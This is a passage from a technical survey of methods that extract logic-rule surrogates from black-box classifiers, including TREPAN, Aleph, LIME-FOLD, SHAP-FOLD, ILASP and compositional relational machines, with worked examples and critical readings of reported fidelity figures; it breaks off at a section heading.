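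| Protein-coding DNA | 94.1% | 90.3% | 91.4% | 92.4% | 155.0 | 10.0 |
| Congressional votes | 92.2% | 89.2% | 90.8% | 95.9% | 20.1 | 11.2 |

TREPAN's trees were smaller and more accurate than C4.5's on all four data sets. The comparison does not show how much of this is due to the queries, because TREPAN also used different labels and more complex tests of the form "at least $m$ of these $n$ conditions hold". A later study, *Interpreting Blackbox Models via Model Extraction* (2017), provides some evidence that the queries themselves help. It reports that trees grown with active sampling had higher fidelity than those of the standard learner CART on every problem, and that the sampling greatly reduced overfitting in larger trees.

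TREPAN draws each feature of a generated input separately, so it loses the relationships between features, except where the path to the node imposes them. A generated patient can have a combination of age, blood pressure and symptoms that no real patient has.

A recent successor, TREPAC, calculates how many labelled inputs and internal nodes a tree needs. *Extracting PAC Decision Trees from Black Box Binary Classifiers* (2024) bases this on the theory of "probably approximately correct" (PAC) learning. The simplest textbook result of that theory concerns a finite class $\mathcal{T}$ of candidate models. Suppose that a candidate agrees with the black box on all of $n$ random inputs, where

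$$n \ge \frac{1}{\varepsilon}\left(\ln|\mathcal{T}| + \ln\frac{1}{\delta}\right).$$

If a set of clauses agrees with the black box on every input in a large enough random sample, then with probability at least $1-\delta$ it disagrees with the black box on at most a share $\varepsilon$ of inputs. For a million candidate sets, with $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$ both at 0.05, 337 sampled inputs are enough. The guarantee holds only for new inputs from the same distribution as the sample.

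### The region behind a fidelity figure

The same caution applies to any fidelity figure. Suppose a surrogate disagrees with the black box throughout one region and agrees with it everywhere else. If 2% of natural inputs fall in that region, its fidelity on natural inputs is 98%. If the region takes up 40% of the feature space, its fidelity on uniformly sampled inputs is 60%. *SoK* (2026), a survey of attacks that use explanations to copy a model, warns that a copy can have high fidelity on natural test data and still miss branches of a tree that the data never reach. Some of the studies it covers therefore also test on uniform samples.

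*Faithful to What?* (2025) measured how closely a linear surrogate imitated a neural network that predicted California house prices. The network was trained on the middle 80% of the income range. The surrogate's fidelity, on a scale suited to numerical predictions, was stable within that range and among the highest incomes. It fell to 0.289 for the lowest 10% of incomes because the network's behaviour there was far from linear.

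Poyiadzi, Renard and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding surrogate explanations*, found that a smaller region gives a better trade-off between fidelity and complexity. Local methods therefore measure fidelity on inputs close to the one they explain. *Enhancing LIME using Neural Decision Trees* (2026), for example, measures it on random variations of a single input, and a high score on those variations is not evidence of fidelity in the rest of the input space. A global fidelity score can also hide large differences between rules. State and colleagues report fidelity separately for each leaf of a surrogate tree, so a user can see how far to trust the rule that applies to a particular input.

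### How Aleph searches for clauses

Relational clauses need a different search from TREPAN's, because an object can have any number of parts. The ILP program Aleph, which failed on the poker hands in the previous section for want of suitable relations, uses a method known as covering. The manual in SWI-Prolog's *aleph* gives four steps:

1. Pick a positive example that the clauses found so far don't cover. By default, this is the next one in the file.
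2. Build its bottom clause, the most specific clause in the mode language that covers it. This clause usually has many literals, since it includes everything that the background knowledge and the modes allow one to state about the example.
3. Search the more general clauses, roughly those with some subset of the bottom clause's literals, for the one with the best score. The default score is $P - N$, the number of positive examples that the clause covers minus the number of negative ones.
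4. Add this clause to the theory, remove the positive examples it covers, and return to step 1.

The bottom clause narrows the search to clauses that cover at least the chosen example. Aleph can also use the score to skip clauses. Adding a literal never increases the number of examples a clause covers, so if a clause covers $P$ positive examples, none of its extensions can score more than $P$. Aleph can skip all of these extensions if it has already found a clause that scores $P$. By default, it accepts only clauses that cover no negative examples and have at most four literals, including the head, and it stops a search after 5,000 clauses.

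### Six trains by hand

Here are six invented trains with two cars each. A train is truly eastbound if it has a short closed car. The black box classifies every train correctly except t4.

| Train | One car | Other car | True direction | Black box |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| t1 | short, closed | long, open | east | east |
| t2 | short, closed | short, open | east | east |
| t3 | short, closed | long, closed | east | east |
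| t4 | short, open | long, closed | west | east |
| t5 | long, open | long, closed | west | west |
| t6 | short, open | long, open | west | west |

Aleph starts with t1, whose bottom clause is:

`eastbound(X) ← has_car(X,Y), short(Y), closed(Y), has_car(X,Z), long(Z), open(Z)`

Its body has six literals and therefore 64 subsets. Only 25 of these satisfy the modes, since `short(Y)` needs `has_car(X,Y)` before it, and 14 of the 25 are within the length limit. On these trains, the 14 clauses amount to seven different conditions:

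| The train has a car that is | Positives covered | Negatives covered | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| anything | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| short | 4 | 1 | 3 |
| closed | 4 | 1 | 3 |
| long | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| open | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| short and closed | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| long and open | 1 | 2 | −1 |

Only "short and closed" covers no negatives, so Aleph adds that clause and removes t1, t2 and t3. If the black box had classified t4 correctly, the search would end here with the true rule.

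Train t4 is still uncovered, so Aleph builds its bottom clause next. Every short clause that covers t4 also covers t5 or t6. For example, like t4, t5 has a long closed car and t6 has a short open one. Aleph finds no acceptable clause, so it adds the example itself, `eastbound(t4)`, to the theory. The theory now agrees with the black box on all six trains, but its second entry applies only to t4.

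Suppose the user raises the limit to five literals. Starting from t1, Aleph finds the same first clause, but for t4 there is now an acceptable one:

`eastbound(X) ← has_car(X,Y), short(Y), has_car(X,Z), closed(Z)`

This is C4 from the previous section, "has a short car and a closed car". It also covers t1, t2 and t3, so the first clause is redundant. If t4 had come first in the file, Aleph would have found C4 immediately, with a score of 4, and stopped. In both cases, because of the wrong label, Aleph ends up with a rule about two cars instead of one car.

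Both theories reproduce all six labels, but they classify new trains like t4 differently. If the black box calls most trains with a short open car and a long closed car eastbound, its mistake is systematic and C4 is the better surrogate. If t4 is an isolated case, C4 will be wrong about all the other trains of this kind. The builder can check which is true by generating more of these trains and running the black box on them.

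Two of Aleph's settings let it ignore odd labels. Requiring each clause to cover at least two positive examples excludes `eastbound(t4)` and leaves the true rule, which agrees with the labels on five of the six trains. Allowing a clause to cover one negative example works less well here, because "has a short car" and "has a closed car" then tie with the true rule at a score of 3. LIME-FOLD and ILASP, which the next section covers, handle such cases with exceptions and weights.

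### LIME-Aleph: one image at a time

LIME-Aleph applies the same search to a single image. It builds on LIME, a 2016 method that divides an image into patches, blanks out random sets of them and records how the black box's output changes. LIME then fits a linear model $g$ that minimises

$$\sum_{z} \pi_x(z)\,\big(f(z) - g(z')\big)^2,$$

where $z$ is an altered image, $z'$ lists which patches are still visible in it, and $\pi_x(z)$ gives more weight to images similar to the original $x$. The result is a weight for each patch. Such weights can show that a green patch and a blue patch both matter, but not that the green one has to be on the left.

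*Enriching Visual with Verbal Explanations for Relational Concepts* (Rabold, Deininger and colleagues, 2019) added relations between parts of an image. The images show coloured squares on an eight-by-eight grid. LIME selects the $k$ most important grid cells, which become the objects of the background knowledge. The cells' colours and positions supply literals such as `has_color` and `left_of`. For every relation between two selected cells, the program swaps the cells in the image and runs the network on the result. The new image becomes a positive example if the network's score for the class is at least 0.8, and a negative example otherwise. Aleph then searches for rules that fit these examples.

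In the first task, the network had learned to recognise images with a green square to the left of a blue one. With $k=3$, one image yielded three positive and four negative examples, and Aleph found a rule that fits all seven. The version that Rabold prints is equivalent to:

`concept(X) ← contains(Y,X), contains(Z,X), left_of(Y,Z), has_color(Y,green), has_color(Z,blue)`

The second task was to explain a tower, which is a blue square with a green and a cyan square stacked on it in either order. From five positive and six negative examples, Aleph learned that a cyan square must be directly on another square. This rule was right for nine of the eleven examples (81.82%). With $k=4$, the rule was that a cyan square must be somewhere above a blue one. Rabold and colleagues acknowledge that both rules are too general.

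There are fewer distinct images than examples, so there is less evidence here than there appears to be. Three cells form only three pairs, so swapping them can produce at most three new images, however many relations hold between the cells. The seven examples of the first task therefore come from at most four distinct images. In the tower, the upper two squares are adjacent, so four relations hold between them (`on`, `under`, `top_of` and `bottom_of`). Swapping these squares still leaves a tower, so the four relations give four positives, and the original image makes five. The lower two squares also have four relations, and the top and bottom squares have two, which gives six negatives. These eleven examples contain only four distinct images, and the rule is wrong about one that appears twice.

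A clause saying that a blue square is below a second square, which is below a third, would have fitted all four pictures. It needs six conditions in the notation above, while the rules that Aleph returned have four and five. The percentages measure agreement on the examples that Aleph learned from, so they do not show how well the rules predict the network's output on other variations of the image. Swapping never changes which colours are present, so these queries cannot be used to tell whether a cyan square would do as well as a green one in the first task.

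An earlier version of the method, from 2018, adjusted Aleph's score to favour examples close to the one in question. Each example $e$ at distance $d(e)$ has a weight $c(e) = 1/(1+d(e))^2$, and the search minimises

$$\text{cost}(C) = -\sum_{e \in E^+_C} c(e) + \sum_{e \in E^-_C} c(e),$$

where $E^+_C$ and $E^-_C$ are the positive and negative examples that clause $C$ covers. If all weights equal 1, this is Aleph's usual score with the sign reversed.

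### Where greedy covering breaks

Some black boxes respond to patterns that take many clauses to express. Rabold tested the 2018 version on drawings of invented graves, which counted as Iron Age if they had at least two of three properties: a narrow outline, thick corner stones and a northward orientation. TREPAN can express this rule in a single "2 of 3" test, but it takes three ordinary clauses, one for each pair of properties. "At least 5 of 10" would take 252 clauses. Given one grave with all three properties and 19 others, Aleph returned a single clause, "faces north".

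Rare features cause a similar problem. Ramon and colleagues cite a study in which Facebook users had liked an average of 170 out of 55,814 pages. A rule that mentions one page applies to very few users, so imitating a model trained on such data can take hundreds or thousands of rules. Some rule learners cannot handle so many features. Ramon and colleagues group the pages into broader categories, such as "Machine Learning", before learning the rules, which improved fidelity in their experiments.

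Covering is also greedy. It never reconsiders a clause after adding it, so the result depends on the order of the examples. For example, there might be three acceptable clauses for six positive compounds. Clause A covers compounds 1, 2 and 3, clause B covers 4, 5 and 6, and clause M covers 2, 3, 4 and 5. If Aleph starts with compound 1, it must choose A. At compound 4, it chooses B, which covers three of the remaining compounds while M covers only two, and it finishes with two clauses. If it starts with compound 3, it chooses M, which covers four compounds. Compounds 1 and 6 then need a clause each, making three in total. Both theories cover all six compounds, but they give the reader different explanations. Aleph's `induce_max` command avoids this by searching from every positive example in turn. According to the manual, it is slower and usually produces clauses that overlap a great deal.

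Even the search for one clause can be slow. A bottom clause with 100 literals in its body has 166,751 subsets of three literals or fewer. The modes exclude many of these, but Aleph must test each remaining candidate on the examples, and each test may involve trying many combinations of cars or atoms. The score is often little help in guiding the search. In the manual's sample run on Michalski's ten trains, "has a car", "has a short car" and "has an open car" each cover all five eastbound and all five westbound trains, so they score zero. Yet "has a short car" is one literal away from the rule that separates the two groups perfectly. Aleph's default search finds that rule by trying shorter clauses before longer ones. If the vocabulary is much larger, the search can reach its limit of 5,000 clauses before it finds the right one.

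## Rules with exceptions and rules with weights

The clauses in the previous section contain only positive conditions, which limits what they can express about objects with parts. A train with a short closed car still has one after someone couples a long car to it, so a clause of this kind that holds for a train goes on holding when the train gains cars. Suppose a black box calls a train eastbound if it has a short closed car, unless it also has a long one. Adding a long car then changes the answer from east to west, and no set of such clauses can reproduce the change. A default rule with an exception can:

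```
eastbound(X) ← has_car(X,Y), short(Y), closed(Y), not ab0(X)
ab0(X) ← has_car(X,Z), long(Z)
```

`ab0` stands for "abnormal". The condition `not ab0(X)` holds whenever the program cannot prove `ab0(X)`. Logicians call this negation as failure, and they call rules that use it non-monotonic because adding a fact can invalidate an earlier conclusion.

### Learning a default and its exceptions

Shakerin and Gupta (2018), in *Induction of Non-Monotonic Logic Programs to Explain Boosted Tree Models Using LIME*, build on an ILP program called FOLD, which learns defaults and exceptions. FOLD starts with a rule that covers everything and adds one positive literal at a time. It chooses the literal with the highest information gain,

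$$IG = t\,\log_2\frac{q_1}{q_0},$$

where $q_0$ is the share of positives among the examples that the rule covers before the addition, and $q_1$ the share afterwards. The factor $t$ counts the positive examples that it covers both before and after.

The standard example has four animals. Tweety and Et are birds that fly. Polly, a penguin, and Kitty, a cat, do not fly. The background knowledge includes the fact that every penguin is a bird. The first rule, "everything flies", covers two positives and two negatives. Adding `bird(X)` keeps both positives and excludes Kitty. This raises the share of positives from 1/2 to 2/3, for a gain of $2\log_2\frac{4}{3} = 0.83$. Adding `cat(X)` or `penguin(X)` would lose both positives, so the gain would be zero.

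The rule "birds fly" still covers Polly, and no further literal has a positive gain. FOLD now swaps the examples and calls itself to learn what sets Polly apart from Tweety and Et. The literal `penguin(X)` does this perfectly, with a gain of $\log_2 3 = 1.58$. (The printed trace has already removed Tweety and Et by this point, but then no literal would have any gain, so the calculation here keeps them.) The result is:

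```
fly(X) ← bird(X), not ab0(X)
ab0(X) ← penguin(X)
```

Because FOLD calls itself, an exception can have exceptions of its own. If FOLD finds no rule for the leftover examples, it treats them as noise and lists them one by one, much as Aleph did with `eastbound(t4)`.

FOLD extends an older program, FOIL, which lets a rule put "not" in front of any literal. *Induction of Non-monotonic Logic Programs To Explain Statistical Learning Models* (Shakerin, 2019) shows that FOIL learns `fly(X) ← not cat(X), not penguin(X)` from the same four animals. Both programs' rules fit all four examples, but FOIL's rule implies that a dog can fly. Two surrogates can differ in this way and still have the same fidelity if the test examples include no dogs.

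### LIME-FOLD

The black boxes in Shakerin and Gupta's study are boosted trees, which add up the outputs of many small decision trees, each fitted to reduce the errors of those before it. Their method, LIME-FOLD, turns such a model into one set of default rules:

1. Train the boosted trees on a table of data, for example one row per heart patient.
2. Run LIME on every row to find which features pushed the prediction towards or away from the class.
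3. Write down only the most important features of each row as facts, and use the trees' prediction as the row's label.
4. Run FOLD on all the reduced rows together.

In one of the paper's examples, LIME keeps three of a patient's 13 features. This helps with a weakness of covering. As the search removes examples, an irrelevant feature becomes more likely to separate the remaining few by chance, but FOLD cannot choose a feature that LIME has already removed. The reduced rows also include features that count against the class, which FOLD needs for exceptions. For example, one of its rules is that asymptomatic chest pain indicates heart disease unless no major vessels are narrowed.

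The next table compares LIME-FOLD with Aleph on ten public data sets from the UCI repository. The F1 score is the harmonic mean of precision (the share of predicted positives that are right) and recall (the share of actual positives that the rules find).

| Data | F1, Aleph | F1, LIME-FOLD | Seconds, Aleph | Seconds, LIME-FOLD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Credit | 0.75 | 0.88 | 1,680 | 15 |
| Breast cancer | 0.89 | 0.92 | 83 | 7.8 |
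| E. coli | 0.80 | 0.91 | 132 | 3 |
| Kidney disease | 0.94 | 0.94 | 24 | 0.6 |
| Congressional votes | 0.95 | 0.97 | 252 | 1.8 |
| Autism | 0.53 | 0.86 | 480 | 10.8 |
| Ionosphere | 0.88 | 0.89 | 1,080 | 4.8 |
| Sonar | 0.64 | 0.80 | 834 | 9.6 |
| Heart disease | 0.75 | 0.78 | 277 | 18.6 |
| Wine | 0.89 | 0.91 | 18 | 1.8 |

Shakerin and Gupta report an average F1 of 0.82 for Aleph and 0.89 for LIME-FOLD. LIME-FOLD also produced fewer clauses on every data set except breast cancer and wine. Aleph produced 18 clauses for heart disease. Shakerin reports that the number of rules fell from nearly 130 to six on a larger data set about who earns more than $50,000 a year.

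A third run gave Aleph the reduced rows. Aleph usually produced fewer clauses than before, but its average F1 stayed at 0.82, so the filtering alone does not explain the better scores. Most of the improvement came from the switch to FOLD, which allows exceptions and also uses a different search method, and the experiment does not separate the effects of these two changes.

### Accuracy in place of fidelity

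LIME-FOLD learns from the trees' predictions, so it is a surrogate in the sense used here. Shakerin and Gupta report its precision, recall, accuracy and F1, but not how often it agrees with the trees. They also do not make clear whether they measured accuracy against the original labels or the trees' predictions. They transformed each data set, including its labels, and then ran five-fold cross-validation, which trains on four fifths of the rows and tests on the rest. If the test rows kept the trees' predictions as labels, the reported accuracy is fidelity to the trees, and the comparison with Aleph on the original data mixes two measures.

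If the test rows had their true labels, the scores are a poor measure of fidelity. LIME-FOLD's accuracy on heart disease was 82%. The paper doesn't give the trees' accuracy, but if it was 85%, fidelity could be anywhere from 67% to 97%.

Reducing the test rows in advance causes a further problem for exceptions. In a reduced row, `not ab0(X)` may hold only because LIME left out the fact that would prove the exception. The exception could then apply when the same rule is used on a patient's full record, even though it did not apply in the test.

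### The successor with Shapley values

Shakerin and Gupta (2019), in *Induction of Non-Monotonic Rules From Statistical Learning Models Using High-Utility Itemset Mining*, replaced LIME with SHAP, which assigns each feature a Shapley value. This is the feature's average effect on the prediction over all the orders in which one could add the features to the model. For a set $F$ of features, the value of feature $i$ is

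$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq F\setminus\{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(|F|-|S|-1)!}{|F|!}\,\big[f_{S\cup\{i\}}(x) - f_S(x)\big],$$

where $f_S(x)$ is the prediction for $x$ from a model that uses only the features in $S$.

The new program, SHAP-FOLD, also replaces the literal-by-literal search. It borrows a method that shops use to find groups of products that earn the most when sold together. Each example is a "transaction", each feature an item, and the item's Shapley value its profit. Here are three invented heart patients, with a dash where a feature is absent:

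| Patient | Asymptomatic pain | Abnormal thallium test | Flat slope |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.30 | 0.25 | – |
| 2 | 0.20 | 0.15 | 0.05 |
| 3 | 0.10 | – | 0.30 |

Pain alone scores 0.60 over the three patients. Pain and an abnormal thallium test occur together in patients 1 and 2, where they score 0.55 and 0.35, for a total of 0.90. No other combination scores as high, so these two features become the body of the next default rule. If the rule also covers too many negative examples, SHAP-FOLD swaps the positive and negative examples and looks for exceptions in the same way.

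On a data set about buying cars, SHAP-FOLD learned that a car is acceptable if its safety is high, unless it holds only two people or its maintenance cost is high. The whole program has three default rules, and the first two have two exception clauses each, for a total of seven clauses. Counting only the default rules would understate the program's length.

SHAP-FOLD's F1 matched Aleph's on two of nine data sets and was higher on the other seven. On a chess endgame problem, both scored 0.95, but Aleph used 283 clauses and took 836 seconds, while SHAP-FOLD used three clauses and took eight seconds. The speed ratios are only rough, because Aleph's reported times differ between the two papers. On six of the data sets they share, Aleph's scores were the same in both papers, but it took about five to ten times as long in the earlier one. On heart disease, for example, it took 277 seconds in the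 earlier paper and 28 in the later.

This study does not measure agreement with the black box either, so its rules may classify well without describing the trees faithfully. Their link to the black box is also weaker. As printed, the algorithm takes its positive and negative examples from the data set's labels and never replaces those labels with the trees' predictions. The trees influence the rules only through the Shapley values.

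SHAP-FOLD's speed also depends on the type of black box. *A Clustering and Demotion Based Algorithm for Inductive Learning of Default Theories* (2021) points out that computing Shapley values and finding the most profitable sets are both NP-hard in general, so the time can grow exponentially with the number of features. The 2019 experiments computed Shapley values with a fast, exact method that works only for tree ensembles.

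Later programs in the same line are meant to replace the black box. *FOLD-R++* (2021) reports results comparable to those of XGBoost, the boosted-tree program that both earlier studies tried to explain. *Comparative Analysis of FOLD-SE vs. FOLD-R++ in Binary Classification* (2025) finds that the newer FOLD-SE needs far fewer rules than FOLD-R++ for almost the same average accuracy on eight data sets. If such a program is accurate enough, people can use its rules directly and need not check their fidelity to a black box.

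### Weak constraints

Exceptions still produce a yes or a no. Some black boxes rank things instead, and rules for a ranking have to express how much one consideration counts against another. Answer set programming (ASP) has a form of rule for this. An ASP program can have several solutions, called answer sets, each a collection of facts that the program's rules support. An ordinary constraint rules out some answer sets. A weak constraint rules out none but attaches a cost, so that one can rank the answer sets by their cost. Weak constraints belong to the field's standard language, which *ASP-Core-2 Input Language Format* (2019) defines. They have the form

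`:~ b1, ..., bn. [w@l, t1, ..., tm]`

which means "if conditions b1 to bn hold, add cost w at priority level l". The terms after the comma determine which costs count separately. Here are two weak constraints about recipes:

```
:~ value(meat,V).        [V@2, V]
:~ value(vegetables,V).  [-V@1, V]
```

The first adds the amount of meat as a cost at level 2. The second subtracts the amount of vegetables at level 1. Two invented recipes then have these costs:

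| Recipe | Meat | Vegetables | Cost at level 2 | Cost at level 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pasta with ham and peas | 2 | 5 | 2 | −5 |
| Pasta with tomatoes | 0 | 3 | 0 | −3 |

The comparison starts with the costs at the highest level, and lower levels only break ties. The tomato pasta has the lower cost at level 2, so this person prefers it despite the extra vegetables in the other recipe. If the cook leaves out the ham, the recipes tie at level 2, and the pasta with peas wins at level 1. Costs at the same level add up, so if both constraints were at one level, the original recipes would have costs of $2-5=-3$ and $0-3=-3$, and the person would have no preference.

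In general, let $P_l^A$ be the total cost of answer set $A$ at level $l$. By the definition in *CNL2ASP* (2023), $A$ beats $B$ if there is a level $l$ with

$$P_l^A < P_l^B \quad\text{and}\quad P_{l'}^A = P_{l'}^B \text{ for every } l' > l.$$

Fossemò and colleagues use the same definition, although the prose of their first example mistakenly starts from the lowest level.

### How ILASP learns weights

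ILASP is an ILP system that learns ASP programs. Weak constraints rank a program's answer sets without changing them, so they cannot be learned from positive and negative examples, which show only which answer sets a program should or should not have. *Learning Weak Constraints in Answer Set Programming* (Law, Russo and Broda, 2015) introduced a framework that solves this with ordered pairs, each showing that one answer set is better than another.

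*Ordering Examples*, part of ILASP's documentation, illustrates this with journeys. One traveller prefers journey A, a 500-metre walk through an area with a crime rating of 2 and then a bus, to journey B, a bus and then a 1,000-metre walk through an area rated 5. The same traveller is indifferent between journeys C and D, each of which consists of two bus rides. From several such comparisons, ILASP learns one weak constraint at each of three levels. At level 3, every walk through an area with a crime rating above 3 adds a penalty of 1. At level 2, every bus ride adds a penalty of 1, and at level 1, every walk adds a penalty equal to its length. Journey A has a penalty of 0 at level 3 and journey B has a penalty of 1, so A ranks higher. Journeys C and D both have penalties of 0, 2 and 0 at levels 3, 2 and 1, so they tie.

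To make a surrogate, the builder replaces the traveller with a black-box network, samples pairs of items, and records which item in each pair the network ranks higher as an ordering example. ILASP then searches for the theory that minimises the sum of its length and the penalties for the examples it gets wrong. The mislabelled train t4 from the previous section shows how length and penalties trade off. With length in literals and a penalty of one per example, the true rule, which requires a car that is both short and closed, scores $4+1=5$ because it does not match t4's label. The rule that requires a short car and a closed car, which may be different cars, also scores $5+0=5$. With a penalty of two, the true rule scores $4+2=6$, so ILASP prefers the second rule.

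### Networks that predict taste in recipes

Fossemò and colleagues applied this method to neural networks that predict which of two recipes a person prefers. They took the 100 most popular recipes from an Italian cooking website and described each by its ingredients, preparation methods, cost, difficulty and preparation time. Each of 54 people ranked 21 of the recipes, which gives $21 \times 20 / 2 = 210$ pairs per person and 11,340 in all.

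People ranked the recipes in three overlapping lists of ten. For some pairs, the lists contradicted each other or gave no way to compare the two recipes. The researchers labelled these pairs "uncertain", a third class alongside "prefers the first" and "prefers the second". On average, 17.44% of a person's pairs were uncertain.

They trained a separate network for each person on 157 pairs and tested it on the other 53. The average accuracy was 82.72%. Because ILASP is slow, they built surrogates only for the ten people with the most accurate networks. They also favoured people whose three classes were most balanced, according to a preliminary version of the study, *Using Inductive Logic Programming to globally approximate Neural Networks for preference learning* (Fossemò, Mignosi and colleagues, 2022). The results may therefore not hold for the other 44 people.

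One theory in the preliminary paper consists of five constraints:

```
:~ category(3), value(boiling,V).  [-V@5, V]
:~ value(oven,V).                  [-1@4, V]
:~ value(steaming,V).              [-1@3, V]
:~ value(meat,V).                  [V@2, V]
:~ value(prepTime,V).              [-V@1, V]
```

According to this theory, the network predicts that the person likes boiled first courses most, then dishes from the oven, then steamed ones. It also predicts that the person dislikes meat and, all else being equal, likes long preparation times. Yes/no clauses would need thresholds or a separate relation for "more meat than" to express the same preferences.

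### Global agreement and running time

For the global surrogates, the researchers drew 45, 105 or 190 random pairs, labelled them with the network and gave them to ILASP as training examples. They always measured fidelity on the same 105 other pairs.

The running time grows exponentially with both the number of pairs and the number of constraints. Even with 15 features, four possible weights for each and five levels, there are 300 possible single-feature constraints and nearly 20 billion ways to choose five of them. Raising the limit from one constraint to five increased fidelity by about 11 to 13%, but precision and recall generally fell by 2 to 9%. Precision and recall here give each class the same importance, so the extra constraints seem to have helped mainly with the common classes.

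To save time, Fossemò and colleagues used principal component analysis (PCA), which replaces the original features with new ones called components. Each component is a weighted sum of the originals, and the first few capture as much as possible of the variation among the recipes. They tried PCA in two ways:

- In the *indirect* method, PCA only selects features. ILASP receives the original features that have unusually large weights in the first $n$ components, at least two standard deviations above the average size. With $n=8$, this left 15 of 48 features.
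- In the *direct* method, ILASP receives the components themselves and learns constraints such as `:~ value(pc0,V). [V@1, V]`. Afterwards, the researchers translate each component back into the few features with the largest weights.

| Input to ILASP | Fidelity, 45 pairs | 105 pairs | 190 pairs | Seconds, 45 pairs | 105 pairs | 190 pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All features | 66.60% | 71.62% | 64.95% | 72 | 6,102 | 22,211 |
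| Indirect, 8 components | 68.19% | 73.65% | 65.78% | 64 | 971 | 6,802 |
| Indirect, 17 components | 67.68% | 71.81% | 65.59% | 69 | 2,617 | 12,106 |
| Direct, 10 components | 70.22% | 72.44% | 69.33% | 5 | 13 | 25 |

The direct method cut the time from about six hours to 25 seconds, and its theories had fewer than two constraints on average. But each component mixes all the features, so the constraints that ILASP learned are not readable. The readable version mentions only the features with the largest weights, and nobody measured how well it agrees with the network.

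The researchers also compared the theories with the survey, in which people rated ingredients and preparation methods from 1 to 10. They replaced the weights and levels in each theory with ones derived from these ratings and checked how often the two versions agreed. With 45 training pairs, agreement was 71% for the indirect method with eight components and between 51% and 59% for the direct method. This comparison tests whether a theory matches a person's stated tastes, which the network may not have learned correctly.

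### Why more pairs gave worse results

Fidelity fell in all seven configurations when the researchers increased the surrogate's training data from 105 pairs to 190, although more data should not make a surrogate worse. They compared both samples with the networks' own training data, using a statistical distance called maximum mean discrepancy, and found that the 105 pairs happened to be more similar to it than the 190. They attribute the drop to the networks making more errors on unfamiliar pairs, which makes their outputs there less consistent and harder to describe with rules.

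The direct method shows the same fall even though its searches finish in seconds, which supports the view that the sample causes it. The classifier's errors alone would not explain the fall, since a surrogate is supposed to copy them. They contribute only if they follow no pattern that five constraints can express. Drawing several samples of each size would have tested the explanation.

### What 70% means with three classes

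Fossemò and colleagues summarise the global results as a fidelity of approximately 70%. Random guessing among three classes would score 33%, but always giving the network's most common answer is a fairer baseline. They do not report how common that answer is, but their recall figures allow an estimate. Recall here is the share of a class that the surrogate gets right, averaged over the three classes. (If the average were weighted by class size, it would equal fidelity.) A constant answer gets one class entirely right and the other two entirely wrong, so its recall is 33%, compared with 35% to 49% for the surrogates.

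The run with the lowest average recall over the three classes, 35.33%, had a fidelity of 65.71%. Its three recalls add up to 106%. With that total, fidelity is highest if the surrogate gets all of the largest class right and 6% of the next largest. If the largest class has share $m$, fidelity is at most $m + 0.06(1-m)$, so $m$ must be at least about 63%. This treats the averages over ten people as if they came from one person. The test pairs were the same in every run, so always predicting the largest class would have scored about 63% or more each time. The best surrogate, at 73.65%, beat that by at most about ten points.

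Such a large class is surprising, because the researchers drew the pairs at random. They may instead have averaged a separate accuracy for each class, which also counts as correct the pairs that both models place outside the class. By that measure, 70% would mean that the models agree on only 55% of pairs. A constant answer would still score at least 63%, so the margin is the same. Fossemò and colleagues had written that the approximation in the preliminary experiments was not very good.

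Part of the shortfall comes from the form of the rules. A theory predicts "uncertain" only if two recipes have equal costs at every level. Fossemò and colleagues note that this is much less likely than a difference at some level. If a network labels 17% of pairs "uncertain" and the surrogate never does, fidelity cannot exceed 83%. Treating small cost differences as ties would remove this limit, but the method does not do this.

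### Local surrogates for single pairs

For the local surrogates, Fossemò and colleagues chose 100 pairs for each person and fitted a separate theory to each. They created its training data by adding random noise to the features of the two recipes and running the network on the results. They then tested each theory only on the original pair. These are the results with 105 noisy copies and the indirect method with eight components:

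| Standard deviation of the noise | Fidelity | Constraints | Seconds per pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 65.82% | 2.57 | 960 |
| 0.1 | 86.09% | 1.43 | 192 |
| 0.01 | 96.77% | 1.06 | 4 |
| 0.001 | 98.06% | 1.00 | 4 |

The highest figures are the least informative because, with very small noise, more than 90% of the copies can have the same label, and repeating that label would be correct for most pairs. The researchers considered 0.1 the best compromise. At that noise level, the number of features mattered more than in the global case. Fidelity was 79.89% with all features, 86.09% with the indirect method and eight components, and 94.18% with 17.

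The method was meant to prioritize copies close to the original pair. But as printed, the penalty for getting a copy wrong equals its distance from the original, which prioritizes the most distant copies.

For 5 to 10% of pairs, ILASP returned an empty theory, usually because the network had labelled nearly all the copies "uncertain". The researchers left these pairs out of the results because they saw no clear way to test an empty theory. By their definition, though, an empty theory gives every recipe the same penalty and so predicts "uncertain", which would probably have been correct for most of these pairs.

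Local theories are also slower if a user wants many of them. With 190 noisy copies, each theory took 402 seconds on average, so explaining all 105 pairs of the global test set would take almost 12 hours. The comparable global theory took less than two hours and applies to any pair.

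## Compositional relational machines: a network with a clause at every node

The programs in the last two sections search for a few good clauses and discard the rest. Compositional relational machines (CRMs), which Srinivasan and colleagues introduced, replace most of this search with neural network training. A CRM is a neural network in which every node has a feature-clause. A random procedure draws many clauses and connects them, and training determines how much each clause contributes to the prediction.

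### Nodes with two parts

The input nodes of a CRM carry M-simple clauses, such as "has a short car". Every later node carries a clause made from the clauses of its direct predecessors by one of two operators, $\rho_2$ or $\rho_1$. $\rho_2$ joins two clauses with "and", so its node has two incoming edges. $\rho_1$ requires two variables in a single clause to stand for the same thing, so its node has one incoming edge. No other edges are allowed, so a CRM has far fewer connections than an ordinary network of the same size. Dash (2024), in *"Logically" Explainable Deep Networks and an application in drug discovery*, calls it a compressed network for this reason.

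The edge from node $j$ to node $i$ has a weight $w_{ji}$. For an object $a$, an input node has the value of its feature-function, 1 or 0. Every later node has the value

$$h_i(a) = f_i(a)\; g_i\Big(\sum_j w_{ji}\,h_j(a)\Big),$$

where the sum runs over the node's predecessors, $f_i$ is the feature-function of its clause and $g_i$ is its activation function. In the experiments, $g_i$ was the common choice $\text{relu}(z) = \max(0, z)$, which turns negative sums into zero.

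The second factor is the usual arithmetic of a neural network, and the first is a gate. If the clause is true, the node's value is the result of the arithmetic. If the clause is false, the value is 0 whatever the weights are. Srinivasan and colleagues call such nodes arithmetic-logic neurons. Dash says the inspiration was a kind of network that Alan Turing described in 1948.

Every node in a CRM, up to the last layer of clauses, has a definition that a person can check against the background knowledge. In the deep relational machines that Srinivasan and colleagues studied in 2018, the nodes after the input layer are ordinary neurons, whose meaning nobody can read.

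### Two trains in a four-node network

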